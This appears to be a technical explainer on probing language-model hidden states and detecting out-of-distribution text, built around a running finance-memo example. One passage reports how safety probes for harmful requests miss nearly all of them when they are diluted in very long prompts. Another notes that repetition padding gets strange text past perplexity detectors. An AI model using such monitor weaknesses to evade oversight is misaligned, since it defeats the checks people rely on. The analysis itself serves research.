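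Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play, with the hidden states adapting to the part the model is playing and no lasting change in its knowledge. The final exchange in the chakras conversation supports this. The user asked for a review of the conversation, and the scripted reply criticised the earlier answers. The margin then moved much of the way back towards the factual side, though it didn't become positive.

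The adaptation was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more, or the smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation.

The contrast between generic and relevant questions calls for some caution. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer partly by how well the probe worked on generic questions in the conversations they were testing, which favours a finding that generic content is stable. They found the same ordering of conditions across the later layers, but a method that finds directions without labels often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on generic questions.

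Schouten and colleagues had already found that irrelevant context can change a probe's score for a statement. They put a related or unrelated sentence before the statement and measured how much the score changed. In Llama 2 7B, when the training examples had no preceding sentence, an unrelated sentence often changed the score about as much as a related one. Including related sentences in the training examples reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

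Another objection is that the question itself might change what the probe measures, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used probes for states such as happy versus sad. Asking a model to rate its own state shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it by the same amount. This effect can't easily explain the reversals, because the answers with no context also came after a question, and a shift that affects "Yes" and "No" equally cancels out of the margin. To cause the reversals, the question would have to affect the two answers differently depending on the conversation.

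### Steering at different points

A direction can also be a means of changing a model's behaviour. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

Steering cannot change an answer the model has already written. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a separate direction for steering, at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the model would answer "Yes".

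With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. For the consciousness questions, adding it made "Yes" more likely both with and without the conversation. So steering that works after one long conversation may have the opposite effect after another. The experiment used a different direction at a different token from the earlier tests, so it doesn't show that the factual direction in those tests caused the model's answers.

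### When the path becomes straighter

A probe measures one direction chosen in advance. The path measure that Hosseini and colleagues applied to prose and random walks doesn't require such a choice. If $v_k = h_{k+1} - h_k$ is the step after token $k$, the curvature there is the angle between that step and the next:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_k \cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k \rVert \, \lVert v_{k+1} \rVert}\right)$$

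An angle of 0° means the path is straight at that point. If successive hidden states were unrelated vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space, the angle would be about 120°, because each step would partly reverse the one before. Straightening is the average angle at the first layer minus the average angle at a later layer.

As the model saw more of a random walk on a grid, the path of its representations straightened, spread over fewer dimensions and stretched out more along one of them. Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to the legal next words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise steadily over five points will have a high correlation.

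Hosseini and colleagues found a different pattern when a prompt gave eight worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and then a new case. They looked separately at the question, the fixed formatting between question and answer, and the answer. The path through the formatting became steadily straighter with more examples. The path through the question became less straight after the first example and then changed little. In the answer, where the model had to give "Riga" for "Latvia", straightening stayed about the same, even though they included only cases the model got right.

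Multiple-choice riddles gave a similar result. With eight examples, the path through the list of choices was straighter than with none, while the path through the answer was less straight. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models have several ways of using context, only some of which straighten the path. The figures for answers may be less reliable than the others, because measuring an angle requires three points and an answer can be only one or two tokens long. The researchers tested only one family of models and didn't alter the hidden states to see whether straightening affects predictions.

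The path also straightens for narrative prose, which is among the most familiar kinds of text for a language model, so a change in geometry can be part of how a model normally processes connected text.

### Probes fitted on short texts

A long text can make a probe misclassify statements even if its direction still separates the two classes. In the earlier example, the averages were $(4, 2)$ and $(0, 2)$. If a long conversation adds $(-3, 0)$ to every hidden state, the averages score 4 and −12. True statements still score 16 points higher than false ones on average, but both averages are below the old threshold of 8, so the probe would classify nearly every statement as false. Lampinen and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the consciousness conversation, where all the answers shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side.

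Resetting the threshold isn't always enough. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) fitted probes on single statements and on short conversations that ended with a true or false claim. They subtracted the average hidden state separately for each format and topic, which removes a uniform shift like the one above. The probes still did very poorly on longer conversations in which the claim came earlier.

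The probes read only the last token, which may contain little information about a falsehood that came before some small talk. When Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation with a fixed request to consider whether it contained lies, the probes did much better on longer conversations. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving the conversations the same ending. Both models they tested had 8 billion parameters.

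*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar failure for probes of whether a model will step into a conversation between several people. A probe trained on three-line reconstructions did little better than chance on complete conversations. But repeating the analysis on complete conversations gave the same overall pattern as on the short ones. The model still represented the information, but in a different direction from the one the probe had learned from the short texts.

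Sometimes a probe fails on long text only because of how it combines its scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to flag harmful requests. One probe, which averaged its score over every token, missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only about 0.01% of the tokens averaged, so it has little effect on the final score.

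Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms in longer texts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a 500-token text would cause a false alarm 0.05% of the time and a 900,000-token text 59% of the time. One probe that used the maximum score flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. A better design averaged scores over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. It missed 3% of harmful requests in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of ordinary ones, despite being trained only on short text. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

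Martorell and Bianchi's results are more encouraging for short-text probes. They fitted their probes on replies to 20 to 24 neutral questions, then had eight models rewrite replies from ten-turn conversations to express opposite extremes of a state, such as sounding as happy or as sad as possible. On average, the probes ranked the two versions correctly for all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. The typical gap was between 2.0 and 6.7 standard deviations, depending on the state.

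In the original conversations, the scores drifted by an average of 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations over ten turns. This drift is small compared with the gap between deliberately happy and sad replies, but it could hide a subtler difference. It is also hard to interpret, because a falling happiness score could mean either that the model's state had changed or that the same state now gave a lower score.

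The same ambiguity would affect a probe for the finance sense of "kettle". Suppose a researcher fitted one on single sentences and found that its score rose from the first use of the word in the memo to the thirtieth. The model might be picking up the new sense, or the score might rise for any noun 500 tokens into a business document. An equally long memo about the office's actual kettles would help distinguish these explanations. If the hidden states in that second memo were as far from those in the single sentences as the finance memo's were, the distance would be weak evidence that the finance memo was unfamiliar to the model.

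## Detecting unfamiliar text from the model's probabilities

Researchers can also use the probabilities a model outputs to look for unfamiliar text, without reading hidden states. They compute a single score for each input and flag the input if its score passes a threshold. The methods below require different models and rest on different assumptions about unfamiliar text.

### Grading a detector with AUROC

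The usual grade for a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If a higher score $s$ means a stranger text, the AUROC is the chance that a random OOD text scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{out}} > s_{\text{in}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{out}} = s_{\text{in}})$$

Suppose three ordinary memos score 2, 3 and 5, and two OOD memos score 4 and 6. Pairing each OOD memo with each ordinary memo gives six pairs. The score of 6 is higher than all three ordinary scores, and the score of 4 is higher than two of them. The OOD memo therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

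An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the texts backwards. If the OOD memos had scored 1 and 2, they would have scored higher in none of the pairs and tied in one, for an AUROC of 0.08. Reversing the detector would turn this into 0.92. However, Saghir (2026) points out in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that if the direction is chosen after seeing the test labels, the result only measures how well the score separates the two groups. Someone using the detector on new texts has to choose the direction in advance.

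AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it neither requires a threshold nor measures how many false alarms a detector would cause in use.

### A classifier's highest class probability

The simplest method applies to a classifier, such as one that sorts a company's memos into urgent and routine. It takes the probability of the most likely class as a measure of confidence, and treats low confidence as a sign of an OOD input:

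$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{k}\, p(y = k \mid x)$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) scores a text by the probability the classifier gives to its most likely label. A memo rated 95% likely to be routine scores 0.95, and one rated 55% likely to be urgent scores 0.55, so the method treats the second as more likely to be unfamiliar. Researchers call this a calibration method because it relies on the classifier's confidence matching how often it is right.

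The method needs labelled examples to train the classifier, and it assumes that the classifier is less sure about unfamiliar inputs. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains when this assumption should fail, using the split into semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on the label, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\phi_b(x) \mid y)\, p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y) \;\propto\; p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$$

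The background factor has the same value for every label, so it cancels, and an ideal classifier's confidence can't reveal a change in the background. The finance memo has a similar problem. Its urgency probably depends on its deadlines and not on what "kettle" means, so a classifier could be 95% confident in its label while treating the memo as one about kitchen appliances.

### Perplexity as a score

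A density method estimates how probable the text itself is. For language, this usually means measuring the text's perplexity under a language model trained on in-distribution text and treating high perplexity as a sign that the input is OOD. This assumes that unfamiliar text is harder to predict. The method needs no labels, but it needs enough in-distribution text to train or fine-tune the model. Unlike class probability, perplexity depends on everything in the text, whether or not it matters for the task.

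There is some direct evidence that perplexity reflects how unfamiliar a text is to a model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues used perplexity to estimate how far a statement was from a model's pretraining data. They checked this on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that its perplexity on a statement was closely related to how often the statement's word sequences occurred in that data. They then made statements stranger without changing their content, for example by adding typos, translating them or using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. As average perplexity rose, it became harder to separate true statements from false ones using the model's hidden states.

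The check on OLMo supports using perplexity to measure how unfamiliar wording is. It gives weaker support for using perplexity to detect a new sense of a word, because counts of word sequences don't measure meaning. The sequence "kettle lapses" is presumably very rare on the web, but so are many sequences in an unusual sentence about tea.

### Results on 14 pairs of datasets

Arora and colleagues compared the two methods in 2021. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the classifier, and GPT-2 as the language model. Each had a little over 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Two of the 14 pairs of datasets had a semantic shift, with classes absent from training. The other 12 had mainly a background shift, with text from a different source. Some of these 12 used reviews, and the rest used pairs of sentences in a task about whether one sentence follows from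 the other. The table shows six of the 14 pairs.

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | Shift | AUROC, class probability | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five topics | News, 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.789 | 0.602 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, other classes | Semantic | 0.888 | 0.754 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.575 | 0.987 |
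| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Background | 0.756 | 0.967 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (RTE) | Background | 0.765 | 0.680 |

Class probability did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on all 12 background shifts except the one in the last row.

The derivation predicts this for background shifts. A classifier trained on film reviews can still use the word "terrible" to classify a restaurant review, so its confidence stays high, while the language model assigns low probabilities to the words about food. When the same newspaper covers new topics, the style is familiar and perplexity changes less, but none of the classifier's classes is correct and its confidence drops.

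A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily make a detector more useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 correctly classified 93.8% of new SST-2 reviews and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews. Perplexity identified the Yelp reviews almost perfectly, but rejecting them would have meant losing inputs the classifier handled just as well. By contrast, the accuracy of a classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on RTE sentence pairs, so perplexity, with an AUROC of 0.946, would have provided a helpful warning.

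False alarms can also be common despite a high AUROC. With SST-2 as the in-distribution data and IMDB as the OOD data, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.979, but a threshold that caught 95% of the IMDB texts also flagged 8.6% of the SST-2 texts. If 1% of 10,000 texts were OOD, this threshold would produce 95 correct alarms and about 850 false ones.

Neither method did well on small edits that change the meaning. In one test, people had edited IMDB reviews as little as possible while reversing their verdicts. At telling the edited reviews from the originals, perplexity scored 0.535 and class probability scored 0.637. This test is closer to the kettle problem than the pairs in the table are, because most of the text stays ordinary and a few words make the difference.

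### Why a high probability is weak evidence

Perplexity is an average because a text's total probability shrinks with every added token. Suppose a 500-token memo has an average surprisal of 2.5 nats per token, or 1,250 nats in total. (A nat is the unit of surprisal when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Twenty tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary have an expected total surprisal of at least 216 nats, so this gibberish will usually be far more probable than the memo.

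When Arora and colleagues scored texts by total log-probability, with IMDB reviews as the in-distribution data, the AUROC for SST-2 was close to 0 because IMDB reviews are whole paragraphs and SST-2 texts are a sentence or two.

Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of a text's length but doesn't remove it. The first tokens are harder to predict because they have little context, and they make up a larger share of a short text, which tends to raise its perplexity.

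Length can inflate other kinds of score too. Saghir tested a detector based on hidden states that distinguished spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when the comparison used equal numbers of spam and ordinary messages in each range of lengths. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the two groups of texts have similar lengths.

Repetition causes a different problem because it lowers a text's perplexity, as with the 1,700 repetitions of "transom". Arora and colleagues tested detectors on sentence pairs with "and true is true" added five times. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196, so it usually rated the altered pairs as more normal than the originals. Its AUROC was only 0.045 on pairs whose second sentence repeated the first with one word replaced by its opposite. Both scores are much worse than guessing, so anyone can get a strange text past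 such a detector by padding it with repetition.

Later work describes the same problem. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for output stuck in a loop. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which discusses such loops as a fault in text generation, cites earlier work in which Holtzman and colleagues showed that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with each occurrence.

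Simple writing also gets low perplexity. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a few passages scored by OLMo2-13B. A repetitive passage and one with very plain vocabulary and sentence structure had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed passage that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. This is some evidence that an ordinary word in an odd role can raise perplexity, but the paper suggests that the effect is particularly strong in short texts, and a 500-token memo would dilute it.

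Perplexity can also reflect how many reasonable ways there are to continue a text. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested whether the perplexity of a model's output could be used to detect OOD inputs. For a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles, the average AUROC was 0.64, and it was only 0.42 for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For a translation model, the average was 0.72, competitive with the other methods they tried. They suggest that an article has many equally good summaries, so a summary can be surprising even when the input is familiar, whereas a source sentence restricts its translation much more.

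The CNN result may also have a simpler cause. *AP-OOD* cites an earlier finding that summarisation models of this kind often output "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles. A stock sentence like that could easily have a low perplexity, even though the model has failed to summarise the article.

### Whether the probabilities are right in the first place

All density methods assume that a model's probabilities roughly match how often texts occur. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on an artificial language whose probabilities they could set, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. The language consisted of the numbers from zero to two million written out in words, such as "one hundred and nine". They trained small models of about 6 million parameters on samples from different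 distributions and compared the distributions the models learned with the originals.

They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where $q$ is the true distribution and $p$ is the model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Training removed 98% of the initial divergence when every number was equally likely, and also when the probabilities rose and fell in a cycle of ten, which a model can follow from a number's last word. When the cycle was three, training didn't reduce the divergence at all. The model would have had to work out remainders after division by 3 to learn that pattern, and the wording of a number doesn't show them. It ended up treating the numbers as about equally likely.

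The models also gave too much probability to numbers that often occur inside longer ones. "One" should have been as likely as any other number, but it appears in "one hundred and nine" and many other numbers, and the models rated it well above its true probability.

Ranga and colleagues think language models trained on ordinary text probably have a similar bias. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models were tiny and number words are much more regular than prose. But if they are right, a familiar phrase could make a text seem more normal than it is, even if the phrase is out of place.

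### Comparing two models

Zhang and Wischik recommended comparing two distributions, and this comparison can also serve as a score. If $p_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{in}}$ are the true distributions of OOD and in-distribution text, the best score is the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, because by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test catches more OOD texts at the same rate of false alarms.

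The difficulty is that $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that all possible OOD strings are equally probable, as if the alternative to a normal memo were random characters. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, suggest a pretrained model as a better stand-in, since its training data cover much of human language. A copy fine-tuned on in-distribution text supplies $p_{\text{in}}$. The score is

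$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \sum_t \left[s_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_t) - s_{\text{pretrained}}(x_t)\right]$$

where $s$ is surprisal. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its old memos. If this lowers the surprisal of "renewal" in a typical sentence from 3 nats to 2, the word contributes −1 to $\log S$. A word in a love poem might go from 3 nats to 4 and contribute +1. If a phrase is predictable to both models because it is repetitive, the two low surprisals largely cancel.

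This method needs access to both models' probabilities and assumes that OOD texts are ordinary language of some other kind. The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| In-distribution texts | OOD texts | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Voice-assistant requests | Requests of two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
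| Ordinary Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 0.008 to length, because the newsgroup posts were much longer than the SST-2 sentences. Their ratio is also a sum over tokens, so length may have helped it in the first row. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on newsgroup posts by half a nat per token, a 500-token post scores −250, much further from zero than a short sentence is likely to score. Length is less likely to explain the result for the emails.

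The assumption fails for the text messages. Spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters, so the pretrained model assigns their messages low probabilities too. When the researchers fine-tuned the second model on examples of spam instead, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but this requires knowing in advance what the OOD texts will be like.

The ratio also did badly on short questions. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, it separated competition problems from general yes/no questions with an AUROC of only 0.13. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model answer first and then scored the answer. The answer adds evidence because a specialised model often answers strangely outside its subject. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath began calculating percentages and concluded, "The answer is: 30". Scoring the answer alone raised the AUROC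 to 0.61, and scoring the answer given the question raised it to 0.75. With a model fine-tuned on law, though, scoring the answer given the question got only 0.13 on the same questions, while scoring the answer alone got 0.89.

The same principle helps detect AI-generated text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that perplexity alone wrongly flags informal human writing, with an AUROC of 0.78 for this error. Correcting for how probable a reference model expects human text to be lowered the AUROC to 0.51, roughly chance, but also made the tool worse at detecting text from different AI models.

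For the finance memo, the result depends on what the company fine-tuned its model on. If older memos already used "kettle" for a contract, the fine-tuned model would give the word a high probability, and the ratio would correctly classify the memo as normal for that company. If the finance department had only just invented the term, both models would give it a low probability. If "kettle" has a surprisal of 8 nats under each model, it contributes nothing to $\log S$. If each of the other 470 tokens contributes −0.5, the memo scores −235 and counts as clearly in-distribution. The ratio is good at identifying a familiar kind of document, and for that reason it can miss a new word sense inside one.

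### The kettle memo on average

Perplexity at least rises when a word is unexpected, though averaging over the memo's 500 tokens can hide the increase, as the first calculation with "kettle" showed. Suppose the memo would average 2.5 nats of surprisal per token if every word were used normally, and each unexpected "kettle" adds 6 nats to the total.

Whether a detector would flag a kettle memo depends on how much ordinary memos differ from one another. The last column of the table assumes that the average surprisals of ordinary memos are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and that those of kettle memos have the same spread around a higher average. The 0.3 is invented but not unreasonably large, since it would put about two thirds of ordinary memos between perplexities of 9 and 16.

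| Surprising uses of "kettle" | Average surprisal | Perplexity | AUROC against ordinary memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.500 nats | 12.2 | 0.50 |
| The first three | 2.536 nats | 12.6 | 0.53 |
| All thirty | 2.860 nats | 17.5 | 0.80 |

The middle row is probably closer to the truth for a current model, since models assign higher probability to words that keep recurring. An AUROC of 0.53 is hardly better than guessing. Even in the last row, the detector would rank an ordinary memo above a kettle memo one time in five. Detection is harder in longer documents, because a 5,000-token report would need thirty surprising uses to raise the average by 0.036 nats, the same increase that three produce in the memo.

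### Looking at one token at a time

A detector can also keep the surprisal of each token, rather than averaging over the whole text, and look for unusually high values. In the middle row, each of the first three uses of "kettle" has a surprisal 6 nats higher than expected, which would stand out on a plot of the memo's token surprisals.

But ordinary text also contains many tokens with high surprisal, because names, figures, quotations and changes of subject are hard to predict. Suppose that one token in 200 of normal prose has a surprisal above 9 nats. A 500-token memo would then contain 2.5 such tokens on average. If they occurred independently, a detector that flagged every memo with at least one would flag about 92% of ordinary memos.

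One compromise is to average over short stretches. The first three uses of "kettle" fit in a stretch of about 50 tokens, where they raise the average by 0.36 nats, ten times as much as in the whole memo. But in ordinary text, averages over short stretches also vary more than averages over whole memos, which cancels some of the gain.

A detector could also require the same word to be surprising several times. This would rule out most isolated names and figures, but not the name of a new customer, such as Brackley, which would be surprising at first and then become expected, like a word used in a new sense. The word "kettle" could produce the same pattern in a memo that discusses replacing the office kettle but is otherwise about budgets, so surprisal alone doesn't distinguish a new sense from a new topic.

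How common a word is also affects its score, because a rare word is usually less probable than a common one even when both have their normal meanings. Studies of metaphor, where a familiar word also takes on an unusual meaning, suggest that this effect is large. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) examined eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, at 154 stages of training. They found that a word's frequency was a better predictor than its surprisal of how novel people found a metaphor. To find a new use of "kettle", it would therefore make sense to compare the word's surprisal with its usual surprisal in other business documents, instead of using one threshold for all words.

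High surprisal may also appear later than the word with the specialised meaning. When a model reaches "kettle" in "Each kettle lapses at the end of the quarter", it hasn't yet processed the words that rule out a kitchen appliance. Much of the surprisal may fall on "lapses", and a detector that checks only "kettle" would miss it.

*Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) deals with this by giving the model the sentence twice, first with a blank in place of the word and then complete. The word's surprisal in the second copy, called cloze-surprisal, therefore depends on the text after the word as well as the text before it. Given "Each ___ lapses at the end of the quarter unless finance renews it", a model would probably assign a high probability to "contract" or "licence", and "kettle" should have a very high surprisal. However, the surprisal of metaphors correlated only moderately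 with how novel people found them. "Brackley" would also be just as surprising as "kettle" in the blank.

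## Detecting unfamiliar text from hidden states

Surprisal can't distinguish a new sense of "kettle" from a new customer called Brackley, because both are hard to predict at first. Hidden states may separate them better, since a word's vector also depends on what the surrounding text is about. A distance detector runs a reference collection of ordinary texts through a model, keeps one vector for each text, and flags a new text if its vector is too far from the collection. Detectors differ in how they measure distance and in how they reduce hundreds of token vectors to one. The reduction is probably the bigger obstacle to detecting the finance memo.

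### Distances that allow for ordinary variation

Plain distance gives every direction the same weight, but texts vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its ordinary variation. If the reference vectors have average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of how much they vary in each direction and which directions vary together), the distance of a new vector $h$ is

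$$d_M(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

Suppose the vectors for a company's old memos have an average of $(0, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, and the two directions vary independently. The two distances then disagree about which of these new memos is stranger:

| New memo | Vector | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
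| A | $(6, 0)$ | 6 | 1.5 |
| B | $(0, 2)$ | 2 | 4 |

In straight-line distance, Memo A is three times as far from the mean of the old memos as Memo B, but old memos are often that far from it in the first direction. Memo B is four standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the old memos hardly vary.

Mahalanobis distance can work much better than plain distance. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.944 in separating them, compared with 0.733 for plain distance from the safe average.

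Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance from a broad background collection, such as general web text, with its own average $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(h) = d_M^2(h; \mu, \Sigma) - d_M^2(h; \mu_0, \Sigma_0)$$

Suppose web text also has an average of $(0, 0)$, with standard deviations of 4 and 2. Memo B and a very long memo at $(16, 0)$ both have a squared distance of 16 from the old memos. Their squared distances from web text are 1 and 16, so their relative distances are 15 and 0. Memo B's is larger because it is unusual for this company in particular, while the long memo would be unusual anywhere. If both collections are normally distributed, the relative distance is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, plus a constant, so using it is much like comparing the probabilities from two models.

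### Nearest neighbours and cosine distance

Mahalanobis distance works badly for a collection with several clusters, because a vector in the empty space between them can be very close to the average. (When the reference texts have class labels, researchers often use the distance to the nearest class average instead.) A nearest-neighbour detector avoids the problem by scaling every vector to length 1 and measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest reference vector:

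$$s_{\text{kNN}}(h) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A cosine detector typically scores a new text by its similarity to the most similar reference text. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2(1 - \cos)$, so the detector ranks texts exactly as a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ does.

Mahalanobis distance needs much more reference data than cosine distance because it uses the inverse of a covariance matrix. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are at least 4,097 reference texts. Researchers can add a small constant to each variance to make the matrix invertible, but the result is then partly an assumption. Cosine distance can work with a handful of texts. In one test in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023)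 fine-tuned a model on one labelled example per class. Mahalanobis distance then scored exactly 0.5, probably because there were too few examples to determine the covariance, while cosine distance scored 0.954.

### Where the reference texts come from

Testing whether a text is unlike a model's training data would require using that training data as the reference collection, which is rarely possible. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that many companies keep their corpora secret, and that even a public corpus is too large to process in full and so diverse that a small sample could be biased. Saving one 4,096-number hidden state for each of 15 trillion tokens, at two bytes per number, would take about 120 million gigabytes for a single layer. Saving only the average and covariance of the hidden states would take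 far less storage, but computing them would still require running the model over the whole corpus.

In practice, researchers use texts from a particular task as their in-distribution data. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) say explicitly in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that their in-distribution data come from the task and not from pretraining. A detector built on old company memos can therefore estimate whether a new memo is unlike them, but not whether the language model has ever trained on anything similar.

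### Results from 2023

Early results were very good when the unfamiliar texts came from a different source than the reference texts. Uppaal and colleagues used hidden states from RoBERTa without fine-tuning it. With newsgroup posts as the reference, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.990 against each of seven other datasets, including film reviews and requests to a voice assistant. The AUROC fell to 0.550 when the reference and unfamiliar texts were news headlines from the same collection but on different topics. Nearest neighbours did better, with 0.816.

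Fine-tuning reversed this. RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify the familiar headlines scored 0.877 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.925 with nearest neighbours, but fine-tuned versions did worse than the original model on texts from other sources. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the original model puts each source in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits a source into a cluster for each class. Texts from other sources can then end up in the gaps between these clusters.

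Liu, Zhan and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA, an early family of open models from Meta. They used the last token's hidden state, again without fine-tuning. The table compares cosine distance with the probability the model gave its most likely class.

| Reference texts | Unfamiliar texts | Cosine, 7 billion parameters | Cosine, 65 billion parameters | Class probability, 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
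| Film reviews | Texts from other tasks | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.776 |
| Newsgroup posts | Texts from other tasks | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.616 |
| Some kinds of banking request | Other kinds of banking request | 0.891 | 0.956 | 0.823 |
| Some kinds of travel request | Other kinds of travel request | 0.887 | 0.976 | 0.739 |

The larger model was clearly better at separating requests on the same subject. Liu, Zhan and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to isotropy, meaning the hidden states spread out in all directions instead of lying in a narrow cone. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a detector can rank texts correctly even if every cosine is between 0.95 and 1.

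Differences in text length may also partly explain some of the highest scores. Uppaal and colleagues distinguished IMDB film reviews from SST-2 sentences with an AUROC of 0.996, but the average IMDB review has about 231 words and the average SST-2 text has fewer than ten (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023, *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*).

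Baran and colleagues tested eight detectors on RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned as classifiers, and found background shift particularly hard to detect. This need not conflict with Uppaal and colleagues' 0.996, because their score on the same pair fell to 0.893 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Baran and colleagues also made nonsense headlines by shuffling all the words within each news category and redistributing them into new headlines. The best detector, nearest neighbours, distinguished real headlines from nonsense with an AUROC of only 0.676 when the nonsense came from familiar categories. It reached 0.887 when the nonsense came from unfamiliar categories, and 0.996 for text in other languages. The detectors evidently responded more to which words a headline contained than to how the words fitted together. They may therefore miss the finance memo, which has familiar words in a normal order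 and differs only in what one of them means.

### What averaging does to thirty words

A common way to get one vector for a text is to average the hidden states of all its tokens. Suppose the specialised sense moves each of the memo's thirty "kettle" vectors by a distance $d$ in the same direction, and the other 470 vectors stay where they are. The average then moves by

$$\frac{30\,d}{500} = 0.06\,d$$

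If the thirty vectors moved in unrelated directions, their movements would mostly cancel out, and the average would move by only about $0.01d$. Some of the other vectors will probably move too, because attention can carry information from "kettle" to later words such as "lapses". But most of those words keep their usual meaning.

Whether a movement of $0.06d$ could be detected depends on how much the averages of ordinary memos vary in that direction. Suppose $d$ is ten times the standard deviation of those averages. The memo's average then moves by 0.6 standard deviations, and a detector that measured only that direction would have an AUROC of about 0.66.

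Mahalanobis distance does much worse because it adds up the variation in every direction. With 4,096 directions and normally distributed averages, ordinary memos have squared distances of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Moving the average by 0.6 standard deviations in one direction adds 0.36, which gives an AUROC of 0.501. Each "kettle" would have to move by almost 160 standard deviations, instead of ten, to add 91 to the squared distance.

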